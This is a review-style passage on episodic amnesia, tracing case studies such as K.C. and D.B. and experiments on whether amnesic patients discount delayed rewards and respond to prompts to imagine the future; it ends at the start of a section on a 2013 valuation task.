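# Moral judgment and intertemporal choice in people with episodic amnesia

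## What does episodic amnesia take away, and what does it leave?

Episodic amnesia is a severe loss of memory for the events of one's own life that leaves much general knowledge and the ability to reason intact. It usually follows damage to the hippocampus, a structure in the inner part of the brain's temporal lobe. Many people with the condition also struggle to imagine their own future in any detail, so psychologists and philosophers have become interested in how they make choices and moral judgments. Intertemporal choice, the choice between a smaller reward soon and a larger one later, seems to require imagining oneself enjoying the later reward. Charles Darwin and several later writers suggested that moral judgment also draws on remembered or reconstructed episodes. If both ideas are right, people who can neither recall their past nor picture their future should tend to choose the sooner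 reward and make unusual moral judgments. Researchers have tested small groups of people with episodic amnesia on both intertemporal choice and moral judgment.

### Kinds of memory

Amnesia affects some kinds of memory much more than others. Episodic memory is memory of particular events one has lived through, recalled as one's own experience, such as getting soaked after a cousin's wedding. Semantic memory is general knowledge, including facts about oneself, that one holds without recalling when one learned it, such as the name of one's primary school. Procedural memory holds skills like riding a bicycle. Working memory keeps a little information in mind for a few seconds while one uses it, as when dialling a number someone has just read out.

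The psychologist Endel Tulving distinguished episodic from semantic memory in 1972. *Is episodic-like memory like episodic memory?* describes the distinction as the difference between remembering and knowing. A woman may know that her parents took her to Rome when she was six but remember nothing of the trip. Clinicians also distinguish anterograde amnesia, the failure to form new memories after an injury, from retrograde amnesia, the loss of memories from before it. Many patients in this literature have both.

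The link between amnesia and the hippocampus goes back to Henry Molaison, known as H.M. In 1953 surgeons removed much of his medial temporal lobes, which contain the hippocampus, the amygdala and adjoining cortex, hoping to cure his epilepsy. Afterwards he could not learn the way to the hospital bathroom. *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Damage* (McCormick, Ciaramelli and colleagues, 2018) reviews the many cases since. People with hippocampal damage can typically still give their home address and the name of their school, but they lack a clear picture of any particular moment.

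The same review covers the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the lower middle part of the front of the brain, which contributes to valuation and emotion. Three main nerve pathways connect it to the hippocampus. Patients with ventromedial damage are a common comparison group in studies of choice because they often decide badly but remember fairly well. They have some trouble with memory, but in one experiment that McCormick and colleagues describe, they could pick a single moment from a past event and describe it as fully as healthy people could, unlike patients with medial temporal damage.

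### K.C. and D.B.

Kent Cochrane, whom researchers called K.C., was a Toronto man who worked at a manufacturing plant. In October 1981, when he was 30, a motorcycle accident left him unconscious for three days. He died in 2014. *Neuropathology of a remarkable case of memory impairment informs human memory* (Gao, Keith and colleagues, 2020) describes his history and the results of his autopsy.

K.C. could not recall a single event from any period of his life, even when researchers took him to houses he had lived in and schools he had attended. He could name the people in family photographs from before the accident but could say nothing about the occasions. He also remembered almost nothing of new events. After working in a library for five years, he could not recall its floor plan.

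K.C. kept many of his other abilities. His IQ was average, and he did well on tests of planning and abstract reasoning, though he had marked difficulty producing words on demand. He played chess and the piano, and he could find his way around the neighbourhood he had known before the accident. On standard tests, he inferred other people's thoughts and feelings as well as healthy participants did. But when Tulving asked what he would do tomorrow, K.C. could not answer, and he described his state of mind as "blank", according to Washington University in St. Louis' *Those with episodic amnesia are not 'stuck in time'*. He understood what a future is but could not imagine events in his own. *Contributions of Episodic Memory to Imagining the Future* (2022) recounts that the case led Tulving to suggest that people need to remember past episodes to imagine future ones.

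The autopsy confirmed that K.C. had lost a great deal of brain tissue. His right hippocampus was 91% smaller than in healthy people of his age, and his left was 83% smaller. The autopsy also found damage in the thalamus, the left occipital lobe and the frontal lobes, including small lesions in the orbitofrontal cortex, which overlaps with the ventromedial region. Any of several lesions might therefore explain a task he failed. But as Gao and colleagues point out, the destroyed regions are unlikely to be critical for the tasks he could still do, and this argument covers more regions when the damage is wider.

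The second much-cited case, D.B., was a man of retirement age whose heart stopped during a basketball game in 1999, depriving his brain of oxygen. Klein, Rozendal and Cosmides (2002), in *A Social–Cognitive Neuroscience Analysis of the Self*, read him 24 cue words and asked for a personal memory to go with each. Two healthy people of similar age produced a memory for every word, but D.B. produced none, and his family judged the six replies he did give to be jumbled fragments of his remote past. His immediate memory was normal, and he could repeat six digits. But his general knowledge had suffered. He answered 42% of questions about the facts of his own life, against 92% for the comparison pair, and he dated the discovery of the Americas to around 1812.

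Yet D.B. knew what sort of person he was. He rated himself on 60 character traits twice, a week apart, and his ratings correlated at 0.69, close to the 0.74 of the healthy pair. They also correlated at 0.64 with his daughter's ratings of him, whereas his ratings of her correlated at only 0.23 with her ratings of herself. Tulving had found something similar in K.C., whose description of himself showed 73% agreement with his mother's description of him. Both men had a stable and fairly accurate sense of their own character, even though they had no memories of their conduct to base it on.

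Like K.C., D.B. could not imagine events in his own future, even his next birthday. But he could name issues the public would face, such as coming medical breakthroughs. Psychologists call the first ability episodic future thinking, which means imagining a specific event in one's own future in detail. The second is semantic future thinking, which draws on general knowledge and doesn't require imagining a particular event. The two abilities may be less separate than D.B.'s case suggests. Race, Keane and Verfaellie (2012), in *Losing Sight of the Future*, noted that his test had asked only for lists. They gave eight amnesic patients the same kind of question and then asked them to explain one issue at length. The patients listed as many issues as healthy people did, but their explanations contained fewer details.

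### The patient groups

Much of the evidence on amnesia and choice comes from four research centres. Their patients' amnesia had different causes, most often oxygen deprivation or encephalitis (inflammation of the brain).

| Centre | Patients | Cause | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toronto | K.C. | Head injury | Both hippocampi, with widespread damage elsewhere |
| Toronto | D.A. and M.H. | Herpes simplex encephalitis | Both medial temporal lobes, and cortex beyond them |
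| Toronto | D.G. | Cardiac arrest and lack of oxygen | Unknown: an implanted defibrillator ruled out a magnetic resonance scan |
| Toronto | S.N. | Stroke | Mainly thalamus and brainstem, with a small lesion in the left hippocampus |
| Boston | Eight people in the study by Race and colleagues | Lack of oxygen in five, one of whom had also had temporal lobe surgery; encephalitis in three | Hippocampal loss of 22% to 73% in the four with scans |
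| London | Five men in a 2007 study | Limbic encephalitis in four; meningoencephalitis and recurrent meningitis in one | Apparently the hippocampi alone |
| Iowa | Varies by study | Mostly lack of oxygen or herpes simplex encephalitis | From the hippocampus alone to much of the medial temporal lobe |

The patients in the London group come closest to having pure hippocampal lesions. S.N. is far from having one, so a result that depends on him is weak evidence about the hippocampus, though it may still be good evidence about people who remember and imagine poorly.

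Older research on amnesia relied heavily on Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder that follows severe thiamine (vitamin B1) deficiency, usually after years of heavy drinking. The effects of memory loss are harder to isolate in these patients because the deficiency often harms the frontal lobes as well as the thalamus and mammillary bodies, which belong to the same memory circuit as the hippocampus. Many patients therefore plan poorly and act on impulse, and some confabulate, producing false memories without intending to deceive. Heavy drinkers with intact memory also tend to favour immediate rewards, so memory loss is only one possible reason for someone with Korsakoff's syndrome to take a smaller, sooner sum.

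### Can people with amnesia imagine the future?

K.C. gave his blank answer in an interview. H.M. gave a similar answer in a 1992 interview, saying he would do "whatever is beneficial" the next day. Mullally and Maguire (2014), in *Memory, Imagination, and Predicting the Future*, identify the 2007 London study as the first systematic test in people with selective damage to both hippocampi.

*Patients with hippocampal amnesia cannot imagine new experiences* (Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues, 2007) compared five amnesic men with ten healthy men of similar age, education and IQ. Each man was given ten prompts, seven for ordinary settings such as a beach or a pub and three for events in his own future, such as the coming weekend. He had to picture the scene as if he were there and describe it aloud, inventing it rather than drawing on a memory. A card on the desk reminded him of the prompt. The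 researchers combined the detail in each description with several ratings into an index of richness from 0 to 60. The patients averaged 27.5 and the healthy men 45.1. The patients had images, but these did not form a coherent place. On a scale of spatial coherence from −6 (wholly fragmented) to +6 (wholly integrated), they averaged 0.1 and the healthy men 3.7.

The patients did as badly when imagining a beach as when imagining next weekend, so the problem does not seem to be specific to the future. The London researchers later called the missing ability scene construction, the building of a coherent spatial scene in the imagination, and argued that remembering and imagining both depend on it. A weakness of their study is that the main scorer knew which men were patients, and a second, blind scorer checked only two of the fifteen participants. The Boston group found much the same in 2011 with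 its own patients, who described both near and distant future events poorly. According to Race and colleagues, the patients with the worst episodic memory were also the worst at imagining.

In 2010, however, Larry Squire and colleagues reported that their patients with hippocampal lesions imagined future events normally. Mullally and Maguire reply that these patients were not really amnesic, since their memory was only slightly worse than that of the comparison group. Race and colleagues add that normal imagining has been found mainly where patients could pick their own scenario, or where the damage dated from early childhood. A patient who is free to choose can describe a familiar routine, which requires only general knowledge. Both replies are reasonable, but accepting the first means conceding that hippocampal damage on a scan does not prove that a patient cannot imagine future events.

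One of the five men in the London data, P01, is a harder case for the London view. He was densely amnesic and had lost nearly half the volume of both hippocampi, yet he imagined scenes as richly as anyone in the healthy group. (The Boston papers use the same labels for different people.) In *Imagining fictitious and future experiences*, Maguire, Vargha-Khadem and Hassabis (2010) looked for a similar patient and tested Jon, a 28-year-old man with developmental amnesia, which results from hippocampal damage early in life. Jon was born at 26 weeks, had severe breathing problems, and also has about half the normal hippocampal volume. He scored 42.8 on the richness index and 3.1 for coherence, both within the healthy range. A London patient of similar age and IQ whose damage dated from adulthood scored 20.3 and −1.3.

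Maguire and colleagues suspected that the surviving tissue explained both men's performance, since brain scans had shown activity in it. Mullally and Maguire later leaned towards another explanation for the developmental cases, that such patients laboriously assemble a scene from what they know about the world without truly seeing it. Jon's account fits this explanation. He said he has a starting point and then fills in the details, and he called himself "the complete opposite of a visual person". P01, by contrast, said that a scene comes to him all at once and that he can move around in it. The two men, who had similar brain damage, may therefore have achieved similar scores in quite different ways. The evidence on a further developmental case, HC, is contradictory. Researchers in Toronto found in 2010 that she imagined the future poorly, while *Patient HC with developmental amnesia can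 construct future scenarios* reached the opposite conclusion.

Researchers also disagree about which step fails. In *Narrative construction is intact in episodic amnesia*, Keven, Kurczek and colleagues (2018) gave D.A., D.G., S.N. and M.H. a picture book about a boy and a dog who search for a lost frog. All four had done poorly when asked to describe future events from a single cue word. Using the book's 24 pages of pictures, they told stories about as complete and connected as those of eleven healthy people, although D.G. and S.N. returned to the search less often. Keven and colleagues concluded that amnesia makes it harder to supply details but spares the ability to connect them. Hassabis and colleagues had also supplied details, giving one patient photographs of objects along with sounds and a smell, but he did no better. The two results may be compatible, because a picture book shows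 finished scenes in the right order, whereas a patient given a few objects still has to arrange them in space.

In experiments on choice, a question such as "$100 today or $200 in a year?" includes all the details needed to answer it, so a person could answer sensibly without imagining a scene.

### What a spared ability can show

Neuropsychologists call it a dissociation when brain damage impairs one capacity and spares another. If a man who has lost his episodic memory still performs a task normally, the task does not require episodic memory, at least in his case. Klein and colleagues explain that studies of healthy volunteers cannot establish this, because all the volunteers' memory systems work at once. A volunteer who calls herself kind may be consulting a stored summary of her character or recalling kind things she has done. No experiment can wholly rule out recall in her case, but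 it can be ruled out for K.C., who had no memories of such acts.

An amnesic patient's success on a task shows only that the task can be done without episodic memory. Healthy people may still use episodic memory for it, even if the patient can reach the same answer through general knowledge. The inference also requires that the patient's episodic memory is gone, and the cases of P01 and Jon show that this loss is a matter of degree. A failure is harder to interpret than a success, since a patient can fail because he has forgotten the instructions or what happened ten trials ago.

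K.C. had thirty years of ordinary memory before his accident, and D.B. had more than seventy before his amnesia. In that time each had presumably learned to save money, keep promises and regret things. If a capacity survives the loss of episodic memory, people do not need episodic memory to use it, though they may have needed it to acquire it. The experiments on reward and moral judgment mostly involve people who lost their memory as adults, so they are mainly evidence about how people use these capacities, rather than how they acquire them.

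Someone who remembers very little of his own life can evidently still acquire a great deal of general knowledge. Jon's memory problems were plain by the age of five, but he went through an ordinary school and grew up with an IQ of 114 and a normal vocabulary. However, he still has half of each hippocampus and seems to recollect a small number of events from his life, so even his case cannot show what a person who had never remembered an event would come to value.

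## Do people with amnesia still value later rewards?

Most people would rather have $100 today than $100 next year. The longer they have to wait for money, the less it is worth to them now. Psychologists call this delay discounting, or sometimes temporal discounting. Steep discounters will give up more money to avoid waiting than shallow discounters will. Some theories predict that people with episodic amnesia will be steep discounters.

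### Measuring discounting

In the usual task, people choose between a smaller sum now and a larger sum later, such as $11 today or $35 in 35 days. Researchers use these choices to find each person's indifference point, the immediate amount that feels worth the same as a given delayed amount (Science of Behavior Change, 2018).

Kwan (2015), in *Individuals with amnesia are not stuck in time*, a doctoral thesis from York University in Toronto, used six choices to find each indifference point. If the delayed reward is $2,000 in a year, the person first chooses between that and half as much now, $1,000. If they take the $1,000, the next immediate offer drops to $500, and if they prefer to wait, it rises to $1,500. Each later adjustment is half the size of the one before. The indifference point is the amount that would have been offered on a seventh choice, which in this example is accurate to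 within about $16.

A person's indifference points at several delays usually trace a curve close to a hyperbola:

V = A / (1 + kD)

Here A is the delayed amount, D is the delay in days, V is what the delayed amount is worth now, and k is the person's discount rate. For someone with a k of 0.01 per day, $100 in 30 days is worth 100/1.3 now, or about $77. If the delay is 100 days, the $100 is worth 100/2 now, or $50, and if it is 200 days, about $33. The first 100 days of waiting take $50 off the value, but the next 100 take off only $17. A more patient person with a k of 0.001 would value $100 in 100 days at about $91.

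Some people's answers do not fit a hyperbola. *The role of ventromedial prefrontal cortex in reward valuation and future thinking* (Ciaramelli, De Luca and colleagues, 2021) included brain-damaged patients whose indifference points did not always fall as the delay grew. Like Kwan, Ciaramelli and colleagues used the area under the curve, which assumes nothing about the curve's shape. Researchers plot each indifference point as a fraction of the delayed amount, against the delay as a fraction of the longest delay. They then join the points with straight lines and measure the area underneath. An area of 1 means the person does not discount at all, and an area near 0 means almost any wait makes the reward worthless.

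The measure gives little weight to short delays when the longest ones are very long. Kwan used seven delays, from one week to ten years, so the first year takes up 10% of the horizontal axis and the period from three to ten years takes up 70%. A patient who was unusually impatient over weeks but ordinary over years would get a nearly normal score.

### Why amnesia might make people impatient

In 2008 the anthropologist Pascal Boyer proposed that imagining the future curbs short-sighted behaviour, so that people who first picture what a later reward would be like are more likely to wait for it. In a letter from the Boston group, *How Do Lesion Studies Elucidate the Role of the Hippocampus*, Palombo, Keane and Verfaellie (2015) inferred that patients who imagine the future poorly may be more prone to bad choices. Some evidence from healthy people supported Boyer's idea, as they discount later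 rewards less when they first imagine spending the money.

Not everyone expected this result. Kwan cites a proposal by Luhmann and colleagues that picturing the future reminds people that waiting is unpleasant and so pushes them towards the immediate reward, in which case losing this ability could make someone more patient. Craver, Kwan and colleagues (2014) considered a more extreme possibility in *Individuals with episodic amnesia are not stuck in time*, because some writers had described people with amnesia as living in a permanent present or outside time altogether. A person for whom time meant nothing should ignore the delay and always pick the larger sum, which would give a flat line instead of a curve.

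### What the amnesic patients chose

Donna Kwan and colleagues published the first test in 2012, with K.C. as the patient. According to YFile, York University's news service, they compared him with 18 healthy men. The delayed rewards were $100 and $2,000, with delays from one week to ten years, and all the money was hypothetical. K.C. chose much as the healthy men did, sometimes taking the immediate sum and sometimes the later one, depending on the amounts and the wait. He could not explain why he sometimes preferred to wait, nor could he imagine what he would do with the money. The result surprised Shayna Rosenbaum, the study's senior author.

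The curves that Craver and colleagues later reproduced from this work are well within the healthy range for both amounts. They conclude that K.C. would wait for a later reward, but only if it was big enough. Healthy people could in principle keep their answers consistent by remembering what they had said about a shorter delay. K.C.'s answers were regular even though his memory loss would have kept him from doing this for long. Kwan also reports that repeated testing in the 2012 study did not systematically change how steeply patients or controls discounted later rewards. K.C. seems to have had a stable sense of how much a wait mattered and applied it afresh each time.

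A 2013 group study by the same researchers added D.G., D.A. and H.C., whose choices Craver and colleagues also describe as indistinguishable from those of healthy people. H.C. has had amnesia since early in life, so her result suggests that someone can learn to value later rewards without ever having had normal episodic memory, although researchers disagree about how much difficulty she has imagining the future.

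Kwan's thesis gives the most detailed figures, covering six men with amnesia and 20 healthy people. Two of the patients, L.D. and B.L., have not come up before. L.D. has medial temporal damage, and B.L.'s damage is confined to the dentate gyrus, one part of the hippocampus. The table shows how far each patient was from the healthy average, in standard deviations. Negative numbers mean less detail in imagined future events, or steeper discounting.

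| Patient | Detail in imagined future events | Discounting of $100 | Discounting of $2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| K.C. | −2.68 | 0.02 | 0.34 |
| D.G. | −2.46 | −0.31 | −0.55 |
| S.N. | −2.07 | −0.66 | −0.35 |
| D.A. | −1.65 | 0.84 | 0.18 |
| B.L. | −1.43 | 0.00 | −0.08 |
| L.D. | −0.89 | −0.57 | 0.69 |

On average, the six men scored −0.11 for $100 and 0.04 for $2,000, almost the same as the healthy group. K.C. imagined the least and was slightly more patient than average. D.G. and S.N., who also imagined very little, were somewhat less patient than average, but at least a quarter of healthy people would be expected to discount more steeply than they did. L.D.'s imagination was only a little below average, so his normal choices are weak evidence on the question.

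Kwan's method would miss a modest change in any one patient, because Kwan counted a score as even borderline only at or below the 8th percentile. The patients were also all men and generally younger than the comparison group, which had an average age of 69 and included eight women. The Toronto studies are not independent replications, because K.C., D.A. and D.G. appear in both the 2013 study and the thesis.

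The Boston group provides a more independent check. In 2015 Palombo and colleagues published an experiment on amnesic patients with medial temporal damage. It was mainly about prompts to imagine the future, but it also included choices without prompts, and the patients made these normally. In their letter, Palombo and colleagues say that patients with medial temporal damage had performed normally in every such study up to then, but that the methods of analysis had been more limited than in other research on discounting.

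### Patients who do discount steeply

Normal scores in people with amnesia are informative because the task can detect abnormal discounting. Damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex often makes people discount later rewards more steeply.

Sellitto (2010), in *Myopic discounting of future rewards after medial orbitofrontal damage in humans*, reported that patients with damage to the medial orbitofrontal cortex, which overlaps with the ventromedial region, were more impatient than the comparison groups about money, discount vouchers and food. Like the comparison groups, they were more willing to wait for money and vouchers than for food, so they still took account of the type of reward.

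Peters and D'Esposito replicated the finding in 2016 with nine patients and nineteen healthy people. *The drift diffusion model as the choice rule* describes their task, which had 224 choices between $10 and a larger, later sum of up to $150. But in 2005 Fellows and Farah found normal discounting in ventromedial patients. Mok (2021), in *Investigating the Relationship Between Delay and Probability Discounting*, suggests that the studies may disagree because the lesions were in different places or the tasks used different delays and amounts.

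The length of the delays seems to matter. Ciaramelli and colleagues tested 12 ventromedial patients and 41 healthy people with delays of up to ten years. The patients discounted the large reward ($2,000, or €1,500 in Italy) more steeply than healthy people did, but not the small one ($100 or €80). The two earlier studies, which used delays of up to a year (Sellitto) and 60 days (Peters and D'Esposito), had found steep discounting even for small sums. Ciaramelli and colleagues point out that longer delays probably changed how steeply everyone discounted. This is also a reason to test amnesic patients over days and weeks, where a ten-year scale is least informative.

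Ciaramelli and colleagues also found that a larger reward did not make ventromedial patients more willing to wait, which they attribute to a fault in valuation. Healthy people discount large rewards less steeply than small ones, presumably because a large reward gives them more reason to wait. In an analysis that left out four patients whose damage extended further, the healthy group had an average area under the curve of 0.53 for the large reward and 0.39 for the small one, while the patients averaged 0.36 and 0.40. The amnesic men in Kwan's thesis were close to the healthy average for both amounts, which suggests that they still responded normally to the size of the reward.

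Mok gave the same task to eight patients with ventromedial damage and ten with amnesia, which makes the two groups easier to compare than if they had been tested in separate studies. Six of the ten patients with amnesia were the men in Kwan's thesis. Only the ventromedial group discounted delayed rewards more steeply than healthy people. Both groups have trouble imagining their own futures, so that difficulty alone does not seem to make people impatient on this task.

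Brain damage can also make people more patient. *Reduced Sensitivity to Sooner Reward During Intertemporal Decision-Making Following Insula Damage* (Sellitto, Ciaramelli and colleagues, 2016) reported that patients with damage to the insula, a region folded beneath the frontal and temporal lobes, discounted later rewards less steeply. The task can therefore detect both increases and decreases in patience, but it has detected neither in people with amnesia.

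Studies of degenerative diseases complicate this picture. The review *Subjective Time in Dementia* describes research on Alzheimer's disease and mild cognitive impairment, a lesser decline that sometimes precedes it. In these patients, poorer episodic memory and a poorer ability to imagine the future were associated with steeper discounting. *Mapping the brain atrophy mediating increased impatience for reward in frontotemporal dementia*, published in January 2026, compared 22 patients with 17 healthy people and found the patients more impatient for both money and food. Tissue loss in two regions, one of them the parahippocampal cortex in the medial temporal lobe, statistically accounted for part of the difference.

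These findings are hard to reconcile with the amnesic patients' results if medial temporal damage is enough to cause impatience. K.C. had lost a good deal of tissue from the hippocampus and from the parahippocampal region on both sides, yet he discounted normally. A more likely explanation is that dementia damages many regions at once, including some that matter for valuation, so memory and patience could decline together without one causing the other.

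### Could the patients be answering from general knowledge?

The most serious objection is that the patients' answers may not show how they value later rewards, because nobody in these experiments received the money or waited for it. Patt, Hunsberger and colleagues (2023) point out that rats with hippocampal lesions do discount abnormally, and that rats, unlike people in the usual task, live through the delays and get the rewards. A person can answer a question about $100 now or $200 in a year using general knowledge and values formed long ago. *Gender-Specific Differences in the Relationship between Autobiographical Memory and Intertemporal Choice* suggests that one source of such values is a general bias in society towards long-term thinking, which could lead people to favour later rewards without being aware of it.

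The patients' comments afterwards fit this objection quite well. In informal interviews with Kwan, K.C., B.L., S.N. and D.G. said that they went by a "gut feeling". When Kwan pressed K.C. on what he would do with the money, he kept saying that he supposed he would "put it in the bank". D.A. said that he had estimated inflation and interest rates, which he had learned about in his former profession. None of them reported imagining spending the money on a particular occasion.

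However, the data rule out some simple versions of the objection. Kwan raises the possibility that patients follow a rigid rule, such as refusing every offer below a certain amount. Someone who took any immediate sum of $60 or more, and otherwise waited, would have an indifference point of about $60 at every delay. The patients' indifference points fell as the delay grew, so any threshold they used must have fallen too, which amounts to discounting.

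Most of the patients were probably not calculating interest rates either. The textbook strategy is to accept every delayed offer that pays more interest than one could earn elsewhere. According to *The Neural Representation of Value and individual Differences in Human Intertemporal Choice*, people generally do not know this strategy, and teaching it to them reduces their discounting for at least a month. Someone who discounted at 5% interest a year would have an area under the curve of about 0.8 over ten years. The healthy people in Ciaramelli's study averaged only 0.39 and 0.53, even with the inclusion of choices made after prompts that increased patience, so patients who scored close to them were probably not using the strategy. D.A. may be an exception, since he described such a strategy and was the most patient of the six men in choices about $100.

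The patients with amnesia may instead have relied on what they had learned, over decades of ordinary life, about roughly how much a wait should count. But such knowledge is evidently not enough to produce normal choices, because ventromedial patients presumably had acquired much the same knowledge before their injuries, and in most studies they discounted more steeply. A person also has to use that knowledge to assign a value to each offer, which people with amnesia seem able to do. If they do this through semantic future thinking, they can value the future without episodic memory.

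It is harder to say whether the patients would act on their answers. Kwan cites several studies in which healthy people discounted hypothetical and real money at similar rates, and a brain-imaging study in which both kinds of reward activated the same regions. These findings support the task in general, but healthy people may treat a hypothetical reward like a real one because they can imagine it. The match may not hold in people who are unable to imagine the reward. When Patt and colleagues had amnesic patients experience the delays and rewards during the task, the patients' choices were no longer normal.

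It is also unclear how much healthy people use their imagination in this task. Kwan began asking patients about their strategies only partway through the study, and whether healthy people use different ones is still unknown. They may mostly go by gut feeling too. If so, the amnesic patients would choose normally because the standard task makes little use of the ability they have lost, and a fairer test of Boyer's idea would need to make people imagine the future before they choose.

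## Does imagining the future make people with amnesia more patient?

Healthy people tend to become more patient when researchers prompt them to imagine a specific event in their own future. Psychologists call this the cueing effect. If the effect depends on picturing the event in detail, people with amnesia should not show it, even though they discount later rewards normally when unprompted. Two research groups tested this prediction in 2015 and reached opposite conclusions.

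### The cueing effect in healthy people

*Imagining Events Alternative to the Present Can Attenuate Delay Discounting* (Ciaramelli, Sellitto and colleagues, 2019) describes an influential early experiment that Jan Peters and Christian Büchel published in 2010. Participants chose between earlier and later rewards. For some choices, they also saw a reminder of an event they had imagined happening around the time the later reward would arrive. The reminders shifted their choices towards the later reward, and the shift was larger when the imagined events were more vivid. The shift was also associated with stronger coupling between the hippocampus and frontal regions that process reward. In 2011 Roland Benoit and colleagues found a similar effect when people imagined spending the money in a particular setting, such as a bar.

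The effect has held up well. In *Promoting Farsighted Decisions via Episodic Future Thinking*, Rösch, Stramaccia and Benoit combined 174 effect sizes from 48 articles, including many from unpublished experiments. The average effect was 0.44 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.33 to 0.55, and it remained significant after they corrected for publication bias. With an effect of this size, the average person with a prompt chooses more patiently than about two-thirds of people without one.

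Researchers are less sure why imagining the future makes people more patient. The obvious explanation is that it gives them a foretaste of the later reward, which makes the reward more attractive, but Kinley (2024) argues in a doctoral thesis that this may not be the best explanation. In *Mix and Match*, O'Donnell, Hollis-Hansen and Epstein (2018) tested 160 people and found that imagining future events made them more patient than thinking about recent ones. It worked about as well when the timing of the events didn't match the delays in the task as when it did. If a foretaste of the reward were responsible, imagining a party next month should do little to make people more willing to wait a year for money.

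A second possibility is that pleasant thoughts put people in a good mood, which makes waiting easier. Imagining pleasant events does seem to increase patience more on average. But the evidence on unpleasant events conflicts, as Ballance, Tuen and colleagues describe in *Imagining emotional events benefits future-oriented decisions*. In some experiments imagining them made people less patient, while in more recent ones it made people more patient, which a good mood cannot explain.

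Participants may also guess what the researchers hope to find and answer accordingly, which psychologists call a demand effect. Asking a comparison group to recall recent events, as O'Donnell and colleagues did, makes the two groups' tasks similarly difficult, but only the group imagining the future receives a hint that the future matters. Other experiments have found that imagining the future also reduces smoking and eating. People can try to please a researcher by changing these behaviors too, but they are harder to change than an answer about imaginary money.

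### Opposite results in amnesia

The Boston group published the first test in people with amnesia. In *The medial temporal lobes are critical for reward-based decision making*, Palombo, Keane and Verfaellie (2015) followed Benoit's method. Before a choice such as $30 now or $42 in two months, participants imagined spending the $42 at a theatre in two months. Healthy people became more patient, but the amnesic patients did not. The patients also described the imagined events in less episodic detail.

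The Toronto group tested the six men from Kwan's thesis and the same 20 healthy people. Kwan, Craver and colleagues reported the results in *Cueing the personal future to reduce discounting in intertemporal choice*, and the thesis describes the method in full. At least a month after the ordinary task, each participant named a planned or plausible event for each of the seven delays. The patients found this hard, so all participants could consult calendars and electronic devices, and S.N.'s mother suggested some of his events for the longer delays. Before making the choices for each delay, participants imagined the matching event in as much detail as they could.

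| | Boston | Toronto |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined event | A familiar and well-liked scenario from a standard set | A plan or plausible event from the participant's own life |
| Instruction | Imagine spending a stated sum there | Imagine the event, with no particular activity specified |
| Check on what people imagined | Participants described the events | None during the choice task |
| Patients' choices without prompts | Normal | Normal |
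| Effect of prompts on healthy people | More patient | More patient on average |
| Effect of prompts on patients | No increase in patience | Within the healthy range for five of six |

Kwan measured the cueing effect by subtracting each person's area under the curve without prompts from the area with prompts, then compared each patient's gain with the healthy group's. B.L. gained 1.20 standard deviations more than the healthy average, and D.G. gained 0.66 more. L.D. gained 0.49 less than that average, S.N. 0.59 less, D.A. 0.93 less and K.C. 1.76 less. Kwan classed K.C.'s result as borderline impaired.

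A score of zero here means an average gain in patience, not the absence of one. A few healthy people became less patient after the prompts, so a patient could fall within the healthy range without having become more patient. Kwan's graphs showed the increase in patience most clearly in D.G. and B.L. The experiment is therefore good evidence that some people with amnesia respond to prompts, but weaker evidence that most of them do. Everyone also did the task without prompts first, so practice could have contributed, although earlier repeated testing had not systematically changed people's choices.

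The severity of a patient's difficulty with imagining did not predict how much patience he gained. D.G. imagined almost as little as K.C. but gained much more patience, while L.D., who imagined best, gained less than the average healthy person. Kwan suggested that the extent of the brain damage might matter. K.C. and D.A., who gained least, had the most widespread medial temporal damage. D.G. and B.L. had both suffered a lack of oxygen, which can leave some hippocampal tissue working. But healthy people also varied a great deal, so the differences among the six patients may be ordinary variation.

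### The exchange between the two groups

The two groups agreed that their patients were similar in age, memory and ability to imagine the future, and both suspected that differences in the prompts explained their different results. Kwan and colleagues proposed that personal prompts had let their patients use general knowledge instead of episodic imagination. For example, a man can know about his granddaughter's birthday party next month, including who will probably come and that he will want to bring a present, without picturing any of it. He would have less personal knowledge to draw on if he were told to imagine spending $42 at a theatre.

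In their published letter, Palombo and colleagues called this an intriguing possibility but wanted independent evidence of what people were thinking as they chose. Their own participants had mostly described specific events, though the patients described them poorly. Among the healthy participants, the amount of perceptual detail in these descriptions accounted for how far their choices shifted. The Toronto researchers had not asked for descriptions. Palombo and colleagues argued that if the Toronto group's explanation was right, its prompts should draw more general knowledge from amnesic patients than the Boston prompts had.

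Another experiment in Kwan's thesis bears on this, although it did not compare the two groups' prompts. About a year after first testing the patients' imagination with single words such as "lemon", Kwan retested all except K.C. using events from their own lives. L.D., B.L. and S.N. now imagined the future in more detail, so personal prompts may have worked partly by making episodic imagination easier. D.G. did not improve. He scored 2.62 standard deviations below the healthy average even with personal events, yet his gain in patience had been the second largest of the six.

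D.G. is thus the clearest case of a patient who responded to the prompts without producing much episodic detail. His descriptions included more information from outside the imagined event when the prompts were personal, as the general-knowledge explanation would suggest. S.N.'s descriptions did too, but those of the other three patients included slightly less. A better test would give the same patients both kinds of prompt and record what they imagined before each choice.

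### Valuing the future through general knowledge

In 2016, the Boston group tested the role of general knowledge more directly by asking participants to list things they would buy with the later reward instead of imagining an event. Making such a list requires only semantic memory.

In the first experiment, healthy people became more patient after making their lists, but the amnesic patients became less patient. Palombo and colleagues suggested that the patients had trouble keeping in mind that they would make the purchases in the future. Someone who has just thought of several things he wants, but loses track of when he would buy them, might well prefer cash today. In a second experiment, the researchers displayed the listed items beside the choices, and both groups became more patient.

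People therefore seem to have at least two ways to give a later reward more weight. They can imagine an event in enough detail to feel some of its appeal now, or they can use what they know about their future needs and plans. Amnesia severely weakens the first but largely spares the second. Patients may still need help using this knowledge, because they have to keep the purchase, the money and the date in mind together while they choose. The display provided this help in 2016, as it had earlier in Toronto, where the name of the event stayed on the screen until the participant finished the choices for that delay.

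This account can explain why the Boston prompts failed in 2015 and the Toronto prompts worked for some patients, but researchers proposed it only after seeing those results. The 2016 experiments are better evidence for it because the researchers set out to test semantic thinking. But in the first of those experiments, the patients' results were the opposite of what the account predicts, and the explanation that they had lost track of time also came after the results were known.

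Patients with ventromedial prefrontal damage provide some independent evidence that poor imagination does not always prevent a prompt from working. Ciaramelli and colleagues also gave these patients prompts about personal future events. The patients imagine the future poorly, but their damage did not alter the effect of the prompts on their choices. However, they had damage in a different place and better memory than people with amnesia.

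### When only the later reward has to be imagined

People often choose between something in front of them and something they can only think about, such as a cake on the counter and a holiday next year. Lebreton, Bertoux and colleagues (2013) based a task on this difference in *A Critical Role for the Hippocampus in the Valuation of Imagined Outcomes*.

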